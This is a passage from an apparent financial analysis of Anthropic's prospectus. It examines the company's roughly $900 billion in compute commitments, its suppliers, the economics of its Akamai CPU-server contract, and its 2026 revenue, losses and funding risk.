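The total comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's finances and risks to possible investors before it lists its shares. Anthropic published the first version on 26 October 2026 and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the amendment filled in a total for purchase commitments and leases that was blank in the first version. Reporters writing in October had to add up the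 parts themselves, so their articles give various lower totals.

A further amendment on 10 November raised the total slightly, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the November total is in agreements that Anthropic or a supplier may still be able to end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance and buildings. The Akamai contract could be among them, since Akamai had not yet secured all its data centre space when it signed. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed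 value.

Anthropic's $451.6 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030 averages $106 billion a year, and the Akamai contract's $1.7 billion a year is 1.6% of that. If about half of the $106 billion went to accelerators for training agents, the Akamai contract would cost about 3% as much as those accelerators, which is within the range for Amazon's sandboxes and GPUs. So the contract's size is plausible for training sandboxes alone, but Anthropic could just as well use it for paying customers.

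Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, but Akamai names Anthropic in its own filings and treats the agreement as material to its business. This is probably because the contract is worth 39% of Akamai's revenue a year but only 1.3% of Anthropic's commitments. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the 10 November version of the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers and investors and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides name.

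The prospectus lists a warrant from an unnamed lessor, valued at $1.128 billion. It can't be Akamai's warrant, which covers 7.74 million shares. At $1.128 billion, that warrant would be worth $146 per share, more than the shares cost in late September, and a right to buy a share is never worth more than the share.

### The main suppliers

The table combines several accounts of the prospectus and of individual deals. The Google and Amazon minimums come from Radar Digital. The figures for SpaceX and for Anthropic Direct, a programme of leased data centres, come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The value of the first Nscale contract comes from *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026), and its length and power come from *Reports* (Kobie, 2026). For TeraWulf, the value comes from *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic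 AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B* (Chen, 2026), and the power comes from *TeraWulf与Anthropic签署20年AI数据中心租约，合同收入约190亿美元*, published by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

| Supplier | Main supply | Amount | Length | Could it also supply CPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs and cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | About 7 years | Yes, from its ordinary cloud |
| Amazon | Trainium chips and cloud services | At least $110 billion | Long-term | Yes, from its ordinary cloud |
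| Microsoft | Cloud services | Roughly $45 billion | – | Yes, from its ordinary cloud |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Only those in the GPU servers |
| Anthropic Direct partners | Leased computing and data centres | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | 5 years | Yes, if Anthropic orders them |
| Nscale | AI computing, 460 megawatts | $44.6 billion | 6 years | Mainly those in the AI servers |
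| TeraWulf | Data centre space, 401 megawatts | About $19 billion | 20 years | It could house them |
| AMD | GPUs, 2 gigawatts | – | – | Yes, it makes server CPUs |
| Akamai | CPU servers and cloud services | $11.6 billion | 7 years | This is the main supply |

The Microsoft figure of about $45 billion is an estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the October commitments to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft at $389.9 billion or more. The estimate is that total minus the commitments to Amazon, SpaceX and Google, using Google's October figure of $114.5 billion. Google's seven-year term is also an estimate, based on Cape Fear Advisors' figure of $16.5 billion a year.

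The rows add up to about $600 billion, or less if some overlap. The missing $300 billion or so must be in other agreements or in amounts above the published minimums. Holloway also reported talks in October about a second Nscale contract worth $45 billion, nearly four times the value of the Akamai deal.

The price per megawatt suggests what each contract includes. TeraWulf will receive about $2.4 million a year per megawatt, probably for a building with power and cooling. Nscale will receive about $16 million, which includes the chips. Akamai's servers might draw 38 to 152 megawatts, by the rough estimate earlier, so its price would be between $11 million and $44 million a year per megawatt. That range is consistent with Akamai buying the hardware.

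Akamai is unlikely to be Anthropic's only source of CPUs. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have rented out CPU servers for many years, and Anthropic's commitments to them may already include some. In a statement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider.

GPU servers also contain many CPUs. One common Nvidia rack has 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs and draws around 130 kilowatts. If Nscale filled its 460 megawatts with these racks, the racks would have about 9 million CPU cores. The earlier estimate of 10 million to 40 million vCPUs for the Akamai contract works out to 5 million to 20 million cores. But the CPUs in a GPU server have to keep the GPUs supplied with data, so running a busy sandbox on them could slow down the much more expensive GPUs. Anthropic would also have a security reason to keep unchecked code off the machines that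 hold its models.

### Renting on demand

Anthropic hasn't said why it chose Akamai or a seven-year term, but a long contract may have been cheaper. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It said the short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year commitments.

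If the short-term computing had cost 11% less, the loss would have disappeared. Rijo's quotation from the filing doesn't name the suppliers, but SpaceX could be a large one, because its contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Most of the $5.0 billion probably went on accelerators, so it is indirect evidence about CPUs. Still, Intel's trouble meeting demand suggests that a buyer in a hurry would have paid extra for CPUs too.

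Whether a long contract saves money depends on how steadily the customer uses the machines. Suppose a CPU costs 2 cents an hour under contract and 4 cents on demand. The contract charges for every hour, so it is cheaper only if Anthropic needs the CPU more than half the time. Averaged over all hours, on-demand rental would cost 3.2 cents an hour for a CPU needed 80% of the time and 0.8 cents for one needed only at daily peaks, perhaps 20% of the time. It therefore makes sense for a customer to contract for the constant part of its work and rent the rest as needed. Anthropic may be doing this, using Akamai for the steady part and the large clouds for the peaks.

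On-demand rental also doesn't guarantee that servers will be available. A cloud company can run out, and customers without a reservation have to wait. For a company whose agents can't work without sandboxes, waiting could be worse than paying the higher on-demand price.

### Buying the servers

Anthropic could easily have afforded to buy the equipment itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Akamai is buying $5.5 billion of equipment, less than 4% of that amount, and may have to borrow to pay for it.

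Owning the servers might also have been cheaper. In the simplified model of the previous section, Anthropic pays Akamai $1.24 billion a year on top of the cost of running the servers. It could instead have borrowed $5.5 billion to buy them and repaid the loan in seven equal yearly instalments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a loan of this kind, in which Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent. At the same 9%, the instalments for the CPU servers would be $1.09 billion a year, about $150 million less than the $1.24 billion. If Anthropic used cash that would otherwise earn 4%, it would save about $330 million a year, or 20% of the Akamai bill.

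| Way of paying for the servers | Yearly cost, excluding running costs |
|---|---|
| Rent from Akamai | $1.24 billion |
| Borrow at 9% and buy | $1.09 billion |
| Buy with cash that would earn 4% | $0.92 billion |

These savings depend on Anthropic buying parts as cheaply as Akamai and running the servers as efficiently. It would also have to find buildings, hire technicians and deal with Jabil or a similar manufacturer. The largest possible saving is about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so its managers might reasonably prefer to focus on accelerators, which involve much more money.

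The deal with Akamai helps Anthropic more by saving it work than by saving time. Akamai signed in September 2026 and plans to start service in late 2027. TeraWulf signed its lease in July 2026 and expects to open its first data centre space in the second half of 2027 and the rest in early 2028. On those dates, Akamai isn't noticeably faster than a company building new halls.

Anthropic is moving closer to ownership elsewhere. Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing for its own use. Nolan reports that the company expects this to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Anthropic could later put CPU servers in the same buildings, which might make it less interested in Akamai's further $9 billion.

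Anthropic probably also wanted a wider range of suppliers. Forlini quotes the prospectus's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn about its plans from its orders. Akamai has much less reason to do either, because it doesn't compete with Anthropic in developing frontier models. CPU work is fairly easy to move to a new supplier because most programs run on any modern server, whereas a model needs software written for each type of accelerator. But adding a supplier only partly protects Anthropic against a shortage, because all of them buy memory from the same three manufacturers.

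### Revenue and losses in 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than twelve times that a year later, though growth slowed considerably in the latest quarter. The first-quarter figures below are Rijo's first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
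| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. This was partly due to lower prices. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

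The quarter was somewhat better than the operating loss suggests. Without share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic took the charge because it owes notes that convert into its shares, and those notes rose in value as the company did.

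The commitments depend on much more growth. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio with $106 billion of computing a year, it would need about $213 billion of annual revenue, three times the third-quarter rate. Getting there would take three more quarters of 47% growth, or three years at 10% a quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

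### If demand slows

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service not yet delivered, which is less than the $11.6 billion Anthropic has since committed to Akamai alone.

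In the extreme case that revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion. With the $146.6 billion it already had available, it would have about $435 billion, $17 billion less than the commitments due by then, even if it paid no salaries. This calculation excludes the share sale of up to $64 billion that Anthropic was planning in mid-November. Anthropic might also be able to avoid some of the $213.8 billion of conditional agreements.

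Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, it can lose customers, and if it orders too much, it can run short of money. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That is reassuring if the forecasts are good, but outsiders can't check them, and $900 billion of commitments suggests that even the low scenario includes a lot of growth.

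The Akamai contract would do little to cause such a crisis. It costs a fixed $1.7 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay for decades from its current cash if it owed nothing else. If demand for agents fell, Anthropic would more likely take a modest loss from paying for idle servers.

The risk that Anthropic won't pay Akamai looks small at present. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But Akamai won't recover the price of the equipment until the early 2030s, and by then Anthropic will have spent many times the amount of money it has today.

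Some other suppliers have more protection than Akamai. 钛媒体 reports that a party with an investment-grade credit rating backs the TeraWulf lease, while Akamai has no known guarantor. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon. Amazon would lose far more from an Anthropic bankruptcy than from a few years of lower payments from Anthropic, so it would have good reason to relax its terms in a crisis.

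Akamai owns no stake that would make such patience worthwhile, and it has less room to lower its price. A 10% price cut would save Anthropic about 0.25% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, but in the simplified model it would cut Akamai's pre-tax return from 13% to less than 9%.
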